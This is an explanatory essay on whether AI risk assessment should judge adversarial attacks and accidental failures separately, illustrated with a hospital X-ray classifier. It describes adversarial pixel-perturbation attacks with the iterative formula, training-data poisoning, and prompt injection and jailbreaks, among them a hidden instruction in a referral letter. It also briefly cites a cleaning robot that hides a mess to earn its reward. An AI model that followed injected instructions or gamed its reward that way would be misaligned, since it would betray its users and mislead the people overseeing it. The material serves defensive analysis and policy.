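# Attacks and accidents in AI risk assessment: whether adversarial robustness and ordinary reliability should be judged separately

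## What separates an attack, an accident and misuse

AI risk assessment means estimating how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. It draws on two older disciplines. Safety engineers deal with unintended harm from causes such as a worn part, a design mistake or an operator's slip, while security specialists plan for an opponent who wants to cause harm. An AI system needs protection from both kinds of harm, and specialists disagree about whether to judge the two kinds of protection separately.

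A hospital's AI system that examines chest X-rays and reports signs of disease can illustrate most of the terms used here. Its developers trained it on many past images with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal settings until its answers matched those diagnoses.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different from the old ones, and the system starts to miss enlarged hearts. This is an accidental failure, a harmful or wrong output that nobody intended to cause. Someone might instead change the pixels of an image, too faintly for a radiologist to notice, so that the system reports a collapsed lung in a healthy chest. This is an attack, a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop working. Or a healthy person might submit a sick stranger's X-ray to support an insurance claim. The system correctly reports disease in the X-ray,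 and the person uses that report to make a false claim. This is misuse, the use of a working AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose.

### The new scanner

The system may have been highly reliable until the hospital replaced its scanner. Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under ordinary conditions, which here meant working with the old scanner. The new scanner introduced distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

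In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider systems used on a different distribution of images (roughly, which sorts turn up and how often) from the one they were trained on. They say such a system should still perform well most of the time, and there should be some signal when it performs badly. The signal matters in a hospital, for example, because if the system gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, nothing marks the case for a human to check.

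Engineers can estimate in advance how well the system will do on images from the new scanner, but the standard method rests on a strong assumption. It assumes that the new scanner changes which images turn up but not the probability of each diagnosis given an image. In symbols, p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where x is an image, y is the diagnosis, and p₀ and p* are the distributions for the old and new scanners. Engineers can then weight each old image by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that images resembling the new scanner's output count for more, and estimate the system's performance from old data. When the two scanners' images hardly overlap, a few images carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes useless. Amodei and colleagues add that the assumption is untestable, which weakens a safety argument that relies on it.

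Measured losses vary widely. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided 24,959 chest X-rays from a large Brazilian hospital by scanner maker and trained a separate model for each of two makers to detect signs of an enlarged heart. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One model scored 0.917 on images from its own maker's scanners and 0.801 on images from the other's. The other model fell only from 0.898 to 0.880. These scores are averages over ten training runs that differed by several hundredths, so the smaller drop may be due to chance.

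That result comes from one hospital and one heart condition, but models also did worse on an unfamiliar scanner in eleven of fourteen comparisons across X-ray, CT and MRI. The score of a model for finding prostate tumours in MRI images fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about what guessing would give.

These models lacked non-adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps working under noise, faults and changed conditions that nobody chose in order to harm it. Guo and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images did not provide it. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) reports better results from correcting differences in how scanners capture an image, which improved performance on three scanners that were absent from training for the task.

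The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial in which Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without influencing anyone's care. The investigators encountered a distribution shift and had to reset the system's decision threshold. Finding the cause of such a change can be harder than noticing it. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) reports a product whose accuracy varied between medical centres. Possible reasons include the detector and its vendor, the mix of patients, portable machines and local workflow, but the study's design could not distinguish between them.

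### The altered image

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone chooses inputs or data to make it fail. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested it on three medical classifiers, one of which looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Their method for changes too small to see starts from a real image and repeats one step:

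xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here θ is the model's internal settings and L is its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it. The operation Π then brings any pixel that has moved beyond a fixed limit back within it, so that the image still looks the same to a person, and the attacker repeats the process.

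The attacks succeeded on all three classifiers, both with access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) and without it (a black-box attack). Images that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can prepare them on a substitute model.

Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and ordinary noise rarely produces them. A deliberate search can find them by making very small changes to an image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites tests in which changes of 0.004 cut classification accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one grey level in 256.

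A figure for adversarial robustness means little without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) sorts attackers' possible goals under confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. For the X-ray system, these could mean stealing the model, forcing a wrong diagnosis, stopping the service, or finding out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data.

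The attack also depends on what the attacker knows. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) grades attackers on systems that read tissue slides by how much they know about the patient's image. An attacker with an exact copy of the image can design a change for that image alone. One who knows only the diagnostic category has to find a change that works across the category, and one who knows neither needs a change that works on any image.

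Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying for treatment, in which case a clinic would profit from a false positive. A threat model for the X-ray system might therefore describe a dishonest clinic that wants payment, holds the original image files, knows which commercial product the insurer runs and can submit many claims. The assessment of the new scanner only needs to list the makes of machine, the exposure settings and the kinds of patient. These conditions won't change in response to a filter the hospital installs, but the clinic might study the filter and change its approach to defeat it, which would make it an adaptive attacker. An organisation can find out what such an attacker could do through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail.

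If the hospital's system also reads letters and writes reports, as systems built on language models can, attackers have more ways to manipulate it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of serving its user. A referral letter, for example, could contain an invisible instruction to report clear lungs. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks overlap with misuse, because the person who breaks the rules is usually the user, and usually wants help that the rules forbid.

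### The insurance claim

Misuse can look much like an attack to an insurer, because both end in a fraudulent payment, but the defences differ. Finlayson and colleagues compare altering an image with substituting a real image of the disease, and point out that X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same chest. Either check could expose a stranger's X-ray, but not an altered image of the patient's own chest.

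Fraudsters may now be able to use AI to fabricate medical evidence. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study, only 41% spontaneously noticed AI-generated images among those made with ChatGPT. Once they knew that fakes were present, they distinguished real X-rays from artificial ones with a mean accuracy of 75%. The lead author, Mickael Tordjman, warned of lawsuits over fabricated fractures and of hackers inserting such images into a hospital's records.

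An X-ray system that reports a fracture in one of these pictures has described the picture correctly. The fraud in the lawsuit is therefore misuse of the image generator, and perhaps of the X-ray system too. The hackers attacked the hospital's network, but the X-ray system may still have worked as its makers intended. The same image can appear in either case, so the label depends on which system is in question and what someone did with it.

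### Where the distinction comes from

Computer engineers distinguished attacks from other faults well before modern machine learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, presented the result of work that began in 1980 and first included malicious faults in a 1992 version. In its vocabulary, a fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive is no longer correct. Reliability is "continuity of correct service". A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system.

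In this scheme, non-malicious failures include more than what people usually call accidents. They include the results of deliberate decisions that turn out badly. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish incompetence from true accident, because a court or a board of inquiry may have to tell the two apart. If a manager chooses to skip testing on the new scanner to save money, the missed diagnoses still count as accidental failures in the sense used here, because nobody intended them.

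Avižienis and colleagues also define a vulnerability as an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm. They observe that an intruder can exploit a weakness in a similar way to a physical disturbance, such as interference that gets through poor shielding.

Amodei and colleagues brought the idea of accidents to machine learning in 2016, defining them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Distribution shift is one of their five research problems. Others concern a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, or that covers up a mess because it is rewarded when it sees no mess in the office. No outsider interferes in any of these cases. The papereparately lists two related topics, "security", meaning what an adversary can do to a system, and "abuse", meaning the use of a system to harm people. Accidents, security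 and abuse correspond to the scanner, the altered image and the insurance claim respectively.

Three years later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covered both attacks and accidents, listing eleven intentional failures and six unintended ones. Besides altered images, the intentional failures include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. In one experiment on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Microsoft, where two of the authors worked, used the taxonomy to change how it develops software and gave its machine-learning engineers a threat model to work through before deployment.

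Siva Kumar and colleagues give an example of a deliberate attack in which noise turns a normal X-ray result into an abnormal one. They also list "common corruption", which covers noisy images, among unintended failures. Whether a noisy X-ray is an attack or an unintended failure therefore depends on whether somebody chose the noise. The hospital may not be able to tell from its access records, because by the paper's count, the attacker violates no traditional technical limit on access in seven of the eleven attacks, and may submit an image as any legitimate user would.

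### One word for two kinds of resistance

The word "robustness" makes attacks and accidents still harder to tell apart. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe how machine-learning researchers use it for resistance to both. Coping with a new X-ray machine is non-adversarial robustness and coping with a manipulated image is adversarial robustness, but the adjective is often dropped. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which include both intrusions and power surges. The EU AI Act, however, uses the word only for unintended disturbances and puts deliberate ones under cybersecurity. A vendor who tells the hospital that a product is robust might have tested it on five makes of scanner, against the pixel attack, or both, so the hospital has to ask which.

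The term "safety" is also used inconsistently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose limiting it to unintended harm and using "security" for resistance to intentional attacks, but they acknowledge that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety risk.

The practical question is whether risk frameworks, laws and incident records should keep attacks and accidents apart, and what happens to testing, safeguards and liability if they do not. One position is to assess the two separately, so that the X-ray system would be tested once for scanners, noise and unusual patients and again for attackers. A second is to assess them jointly, with a single judgement of how the system might fail and how much that would matter. The third is to classify failures by something other than intent, such as the weakness in the system or the harm to the patient.

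## The case for assessing attacks and accidents separately

People who want two assessments usually start with intent. Lin and colleagues, for example, use it to separate safety from security. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their view, a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants it and a weakness the adversary can exploit. Without an adversary there is no security problem, but the hospital's X-ray system will still misread images from the new scanner. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, adopts the same definitions.

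A system can work well in ordinary use but be vulnerable to attack, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that copes with ordinary traffic but can be hacked remotely, and a medical system that protects patients' data but gives biased results. The same harm can also need different repairs depending on its cause. In slides from October 2025, Lin and colleagues describe a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. If the cause is biased training data, the developer needs to train the model better, but if it is a prompt injection, the developer needs to check and filter what the model reads. A developer who mistakes an attack for an accident may retrain the model and leave it open to the same attack.

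### Noise and forgery

Lin and colleagues explain the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line, along with a checksum, CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives a message m′, which may not match m. He computes CRC(m′) and compares it with the number Alice attached. If the two differ, something has corrupted the message.

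A 32-bit checksum works well against noise, because a randomly garbled message has roughly a one in four billion chance of passing. But it gives no protection against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and computes a new checksum by the same public rule, so Bob always sees a match. A longer checksum would make undetected accidental errors even less likely, but it would not stop Eve.

To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which depends on the message m and a secret key k that she shares with Bob. Eve can rewrite the message, but without the key she can't produce a code that matches it.

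Alice could use an authentication code to catch random noise as well as tampering, but it would not repair the damaged messages. On a noisy line, Bob would have to reject one message after another, whereas an error-correcting code, which Lin and colleagues also list as a tool for accidental corruption, could repair many of them. The authentication code also protects only against someone who lacks the key. The dishonest clinic in the earlier example sends its own images to the insurer, so it could alter an X-ray and then attach a valid code.

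### Average loss and worst loss

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the same difference in machine learning. Accidental failures are fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so a large enough dataset gives reasonable estimates of how often the common ones occur, although rare surprises remain. Engineers can therefore try to reduce the average loss over the inputs that a system meets, which is the ordinary risk:

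R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p

As before, x is an image, y the correct diagnosis, θ the model's internal settings and L the loss. The distribution p covers the images and diagnoses the system encounters, and E is the average over p.

An attacker doesn't leave the image as it is. Adversarial risk is the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within stated limits:

R_adv(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ ], with (x, y) drawn from p

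Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows the attacker to make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than one grey level. For each image, the attacker picks the change in Δ that does the most damage, and the formula averages the results.

Adversarial risk is never smaller than ordinary risk if Δ includes δ = 0, which means leaving the image unchanged. For every image, the worst loss over the permitted changes is then at least L(θ, x, y), the loss with no change, so the average worst loss is at least the average loss with no change.

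Testing only against attackers may not be enough. A low adversarial risk guarantees a low ordinary risk, but the guarantee can be too loose to help. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. System A misreads 2% of unaltered images, and an attacker can raise that to 72%. System B misreads 5% of unaltered images, and an attacker can raise that to 30%. System B has the lower adversarial risk but misreads more than twice as many unaltered images.

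Which system the hospital should buy depends on the share of images that come from attackers. If that share is s and attackers always make the most damaging change, system A's overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.70s and system B's is 0.05 + 0.25s. The rates are equal when s is one in fifteen, so the hospital should prefer A below that share and B above it. A single combined score would include a guess about s, and a buyer who saw only the score couldn't substitute a better estimate.

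The guarantee also covers only images drawn from p. A new scanner produces images from a different distribution, and it may change the whole image by far more than Δ allows. A system that withstands every one-grey-level attack on the old scanner's images can therefore still fail on the new scanner's.

### The one-in-a-million fault

The risks from accidents and from attacks can differ enormously. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that might occur by chance once in a million uses, but that an attacker who controls the route to it might trigger every time.

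Suppose that a combination of exposure settings found in about one X-ray in a million makes the system report healthy lungs whatever the image shows. Hospitals that run a million X-rays a year can expect about one such failure a year, so a safety engineer might reasonably fix other problems first. Now suppose the clinic discovers the combination and can write the settings into the files it submits. It can send a thousand images and get a thousand false reports. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, this fault contributes 0.000001 to the ordinary risk, but the adversarial risk is 1 if the clinic can write those settings into any file.

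If just ten of the million images were attacks from the clinic, the expected number of failures would rise from one to about eleven. Years of accident records would not have predicted this, because the number of attacks depends on whether someone finds the fault and can profit from it. Qi and colleagues therefore prefer to plan for the worst case when dealing with attackers. This example assumes the attacker can reach the fault. If the scanner wrote the settings itself and nobody could edit them, the failure rate would still be one in a million.

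### Different skills and different pass marks

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, places attacks and unintentional failures in different categories because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traces the different methods to different aims. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security specialists try to protect the system from outside harm, often from an adversary. Khlaaf argues that security schemes for scoring the severity of a software weakness are poor tools for judging how a model might hurt people.

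Khlaaf has a similar complaint about the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. AI developers often use it for probing a language model for harmful answers, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model without having tested how its staff would handle an attack. Khlaaf still wants the assessments of attacks and accidents to be connected, and would often place threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment.

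Khlaaf also draws the line slightly differently from Lin and colleagues, which affects how misuse is classified. If a healthy person submits a stranger's X-ray to support an insurance claim, Lin and colleagues would call it a security matter because the person intends harm. Under Khlaaf's definition, it is hard to see what security would protect, since the X-ray system works correctly and nobody has damaged it. An organisation that runs two assessments has to decide which one covers misuse, or neither may cover it.

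Specialists in the two fields also disagree about what counts as success. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers largely discount a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. Safety engineers would welcome a measure that halved the number of accidents.

This helps explain a dispute over jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research say that when a jailbroken chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that the system should uphold its rule against giving such instructions, so getting it to break the rule is a security failure even when little harm follows. They think jailbreaks are worth studying now because later models could give more dangerous help. Both sides can be right, and an assessment that reports only one result would have to leave out either the low present harm or the broken safeguard.

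### What people overlook when they merge the two

Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation that conflates safety with security may neglect one of them. If it is preoccupied with attackers, it may reject cheap measures that would prevent accidents because a determined adversary could get around them. For example, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch harmful text. Qi and colleagues disagree with people who conclude that these measures don't work because jailbreaks defeat them. They argue that the measures reduce accidental harm and should be judged separately on that. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which found that a defence that attackers had already beaten still made image classifiers substantially more robust to common corruptions.

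Developers can also attend to accidents and neglect attacks. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to the security of AI. This is weak evidence, since a developer can test a model against attackers and describe the work without using the word "security". But Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom discuss the models' vulnerability to attack systematically.

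Confusion between "safe" and "secure" can affect who gets research funding. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded work on defending AI from attack. Lin and colleagues report that proposals about "Secure Learning-Enabled Systems" were all declined.

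Unclear terminology can also affect laws and treaties. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules that they assume cover attacks, while legislators used to a narrower meaning leave attacks out. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both safety and security. In nuclear diplomacy, Qi and colleagues write, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because details of its security could expose its weak points. The same concern applies to the X-ray system. Its maker could warn every hospital about the new scanner at little risk, but publishing the exact settings that force a healthy report would help the dishonest clinic.

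### How medical-device regulators came to ask for both

For medical devices, attackers needed separate attention even though a framework for managing risk already existed. US quality rules required manufacturers to carry out a risk analysis. But Qi and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

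The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014) recommended that manufacturers identify threats and vulnerabilities, assess how likely someone was to exploit them and list the controls they had chosen. In a webinar about it later that month (FDA, 2014), a caller from a diagnostics company said the firm had never provided this information in its earlier applications. An FDA official confirmed that it would now have to, even when applying for approval of a change unrelated to cybersecurity.

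The 2014 guidance was not binding, but Congress passed a law on the subject in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, companies seeking to market certain devices that can connect to the internet must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities that emerge after the device goes on sale.

This history is good evidence that a general duty to analyse risk may not be enough to make companies think about attackers. It is weaker evidence for separate assessments, because in 2014 the FDA put cybersecurity inside the existing risk analysis. The FDA had already published guidance on the cybersecurity of networked devices containing off-the-shelf software, so the subject was not entirely new to manufacturers.

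The FDA's later guidance, issued in February 2026, supports separation more directly. The agency recommends a safety risk assessment and "a separate, accompanying security risk assessment". It says nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling, the way safety engineers do for other failures, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. It adds that a device with a high software risk may have a low cybersecurity risk, and vice versa.

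The FDA also wants the two assessments to inform each other, because a safeguard against one kind of risk can create the other. Its 2014 guidance already warned that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device in an emergency. For example, a password that keeps out an intruder could also delay a doctor. The FDA's advice therefore supports assessing the two kinds of risk separately but making decisions about them together. Qi and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, also want organisations to manage them together.

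### Why a regulator might need the distinction

In *For Policy's Sake*, Hernandez (2025) argues for separate assessment from a lawyer's point of view. Hernandez, who works on AI governance for a large European company and comments on European Commission proposals, finds that regulators often treat safety and security as one concept. They may then see testing with hostile inputs only as a way to protect the system, when its purpose is to protect people. The EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and Hernandez points out that a secure system can still produce harmful results.

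The distinction would help regulators match each duty to the right expertise and decide who is responsible for it. Hernandez links the Act's duties on transparency and human oversight to research on how models reach their answers and whether they follow human intentions. An expert in encryption might not know whether a doctor could understand the X-ray system well enough to overrule it.

The evidence is mostly personal experience, and Hernandez's own sorting shows how hard it is to separate attacks from accidents. The post says the Act's core security obligations are in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Yet accuracy and robustness, as the Act uses the words, matter even when there is no attacker. Hernandez also expects engineers to object that the same people often work on both problems and that a rigid division could isolate teams. The post offers the distinction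 to help with writing rules and assigning responsibility, which doesn't require a company to put its engineers in different departments.

### When nobody knows the intent

A more basic objection is that investigators often can't tell whether anyone meant to cause a failure. Qi and colleagues accept that there is a grey area, which includes people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs turned offensive in 2016. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on rules for AI agents, makes the related point that whether a rule counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk people have in mind, and the rule's wording doesn't settle the question. A ban on deleting files could guard against an agent's mistake or an intruder's instructions.

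Supporters of separate assessments can reply that they don't need to know anyone's intent or explain past failures, because they can write a threat model before any incident occurs. For the agent, they would measure how often it deletes files by mistake during ordinary work. They would then assume an attacker can send it emails, and test whether instructions hidden in an email can make it delete files.

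The FDA's 2026 guidance contains a threat model of this kind. It recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop and replay the data passing through it. Engineers can test a device under that assumption without knowing who the adversary is or what they want.

This reply works for testing, but it makes intent less important than Lin and colleagues' definitions suggest. A bored teenager who keeps rewording a request until a chatbot breaks its rules poses much the same technical problem as a criminal who does so for money. Engineers have to specify how many attempts the person gets, what they can see and whether they learn from each refusal. Engineers can also overlook a possible attacker. For example, a hospital that plans only for outsiders on its network has not tested what a staff member with a valid password could do.

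## The case for assessing them together

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security but want organisations to manage them together, mainly because attacks and accidents affect each other. If an attacker tampers with one component, the system may behave abnormally and someone may get hurt, so a security failure can lead to the kind of harm that safety engineers work to prevent. Netkachova and Bloomfield write in *Security Informed Safety*, "If it's not secure, it's not safe." A patient whose collapsed lung goes untreated is in the same danger whether the hospital's X-ray system missed it because the scanner was new or because someone altered the image.

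Attackers can also target the safety measures. A jailbreak, for example, gets past a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests, so developers have to train the model to refuse and also defend those refusals against attack. Qi and colleagues observe that early red teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers commonly studied. They ask testers to state their threat model, because a test with plain requests shows little about how the model will cope with a determined opponent.

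### A flaw that two teams could miss

Accidental flaws can also help attackers. Take the earlier example of a rare combination of exposure settings that makes the X-ray system report healthy lungs whatever the image shows. Suppose a safety team and a security team assess the system without talking to each other. The safety team finds the flaw, expects it to cause about one failure a year and accepts the risk. The security team finds that outside clinics can edit the exposure settings in the files they send, but sees little harm in this because the edits leave the image unchanged.

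Both teams have their facts right and rate the problem as minor. But only someone who knows what both teams know will realise that a clinic can force a false report whenever it likes.

Nuclear plants already combine safety and security expertise. To protect a plant from sabotage, guards need to know which equipment would release radiation if destroyed. According to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 International Atomic Energy Agency report by two of its expert advisory groups, only safety experts can identify that equipment in a complex plant. Security experts then decide how to protect it.

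### Starting from the loss

Leveson (2020), a specialist in system safety, proposes one definition that covers both safety and security, and argues that neither is the same as reliability. In the insurance fraud described earlier, for example, the X-ray system reads the stranger's image correctly and still helps the fraudster. Leveson also calls for new methods of analyzing safety and security together, based on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a system interact.

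System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method based on systems theory. Engineers first used it to prevent accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and an extension called STPA-Sec extends it to attacks.

The analysts begin with the losses the organisation finds unacceptable. For the X-ray system, one such loss is a patient dying because treatment came too late. The analysts then describe the conditions that could lead to it, such as a patient with a collapsed lung waiting unnoticed in a queue.

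Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work, and what information comes back. In the hospital, the X-ray system might alert a radiologist to urgent images, and the radiologist reports to a ward doctor, who treats the patient. Each acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. In the same way, a gunner may fire on a friendly aircraft because an identification signal failed or because an enemy faked one.

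The analysts then take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. The system might give an urgent warning about a healthy chest, which would make sicker patients wait longer. It might give no warning about a collapsed lung, or give one only after the patient has gone home. The warning might also vanish from the screen before anyone reads it. Even a correct warning can end up in the wrong place, such as another patient's record.

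Up to this point the analysts have not needed to mention an attacker. In the last step they ask what could cause each unsafe action, and here STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. For a missing warning about a collapsed lung, their list might begin like this:

| Where the problem starts | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The image | A new scanner produces images unlike the training data | Someone alters the pixels |
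| The model | An update makes it worse at reading images from portable machines | Someone corrupts the training data |
| The warning's route to the radiologist | A network fault delays the warning | An intruder blocks the warning |
| The radiologist's beliefs | The radiologist doesn't know that the system is down | An intruder makes a stopped system look as if it is running |

Listing the causes together lets the hospital look for safeguards that work against several of them. If a radiologist looks at every chest X-ray within an hour, a missing warning does less damage whatever the cause. A digital signature on the image file would deal with at most one of the eight entries, the altered pixels. Such quick checks by a radiologist are expensive, however, and might use up the time the hospital bought the system to save.

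STPA has a stronger record than its security extension, STPA-Sec. In comparisons with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA found the accident scenarios they found and many more in which no component had failed. In 2014 the developers of STPA-Sec had promising case studies but had not yet finished a formal comparison with red teams. The method also does not estimate how likely each cause is. Analysts who know little about security may leave the last column of the table nearly empty.

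### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) argues for coordinating safety and security because both aim to prevent a large release of radioactive material. Some measures serve both. The containment building keeps radiation in after an accident and protects the reactor from assault. Backup equipment keeps the plant safe when one set fails and forces a saboteur to disable several targets.

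Other measures help with one and hinder the other. A barrier that slows intruders can also slow firefighters or block an escape route. Guards may take up positions from which their gunfire could hit critical safety equipment. The 2010 report recommends that specialists from both fields look for a solution together and, if they cannot remove the conflict, choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public. It also recommends that a single management structure at each plant have ultimate responsibility for both safety and security.

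The report adds that the acceptable risk is "presumptively the same" whatever sets off the event, which is a substantial argument for joint assessment. Suppose the hospital will tolerate ten dangerous missed diagnoses a year. If the safety and security teams apply that limit separately, they could both approve a system that causes eight by accident and eight through attacks, for a total of sixteen. In a joint assessment, the hospital would add the two figures and reject the system.

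It is difficult to get a figure for attacks. The 2010 report acknowledges that probabilistic methods are hard to apply to security, and the FDA makes a similar point about medical devices, though the 2023 report finds that parts of these methods are becoming useful. Still, the hospital might have to work with a range. If attacks could cause anywhere from zero to fifty missed diagnoses, adding them to eight accidental ones would not help the hospital much.

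By 2023 the IAEA's advisers judged that separate cultures for safety and security had been "necessary and useful" while security was still becoming a priority, but that it was time to bring them closer. They recommended a common glossary, a common process for writing standards and more work on an integrated assessment method. They also accepted that each field would keep some special requirements. A task force had proposed in 2009 that the IAEA eventually merge its safety standards with its security guidance, but the agency had still not done so.

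These reports offer expert advice, and neither compares the records of countries with one nuclear regulator and countries with two. Governments also give nuclear operators a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. It can cover the attackers' numbers, weapons and contacts inside the plant. Hospitals usually get no such help, and the maker of an X-ray system generally has to write its own threat model.

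Language is a weaker precedent. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, but their speakers can still assess the two separately. Qi and colleagues recount that nuclear negotiators had to specify the difference clearly, particularly in translation, and warn of a similar misunderstanding over AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that includes attacks, and surprise countries that are used to discussing safety and security separately in international talks.

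### All hazards in one law

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) covers accidents and attacks together in cybersecurity. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors, including healthcare, to take an "all-hazards approach" to protecting their networks and information systems. The threats listed in recital 79 include theft, fire, flood, power failures, human error and malicious acts. A companion directive from the same year, on the resilience of critical organisations, also covers all hazards, "whether natural or man-made, accidental or intentional".

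NIS 2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that depend on a network. The definition doesn't mention intent, so if a hospital's X-ray service stops for a day, the hospital may have to report it whether criminals locked the files or a burst pipe flooded the server room.

Intent becomes relevant when the hospital reports the incident. Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, the hospital must send an early warning that says, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and within a month after that, a final report giving the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. If the authorities suspect a crime, they also advise the hospital on how to report it to the police.

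This arrangement is practical in the first hours of an incident, when the cause may still be unknown. The hospital can start the process without deciding whether it is dealing with an attack, and correct its first guess later.

But a law that covers every kind of cause may still leave out some kinds of harm. Suppose the new scanner works properly and the images arrive intact, but the X-ray system misses enlarged hearts because it was not trained on such images. Patients may suffer, but it is doubtful that the error compromises the data or the service in the directive's sense. NIS 2 treats accidents as a network security problem, so the hospital would still need a separate way to catch wrong diagnoses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend NIS 2 to simplify it and align it with a planned new Cybersecurity Act.

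### When one side takes over

The gap in NIS 2 points to a common objection to joint assessment, that one team's habits will dominate. Safety engineers might give an attack a low score because it has never happened. Security specialists might keep the scanner fault secret when other hospitals need to hear about it. The IAEA's advisers describe the same difference at nuclear plants, where safety staff share their experience widely and security staff, who often come from the military or the police, restrict information to those who need it.

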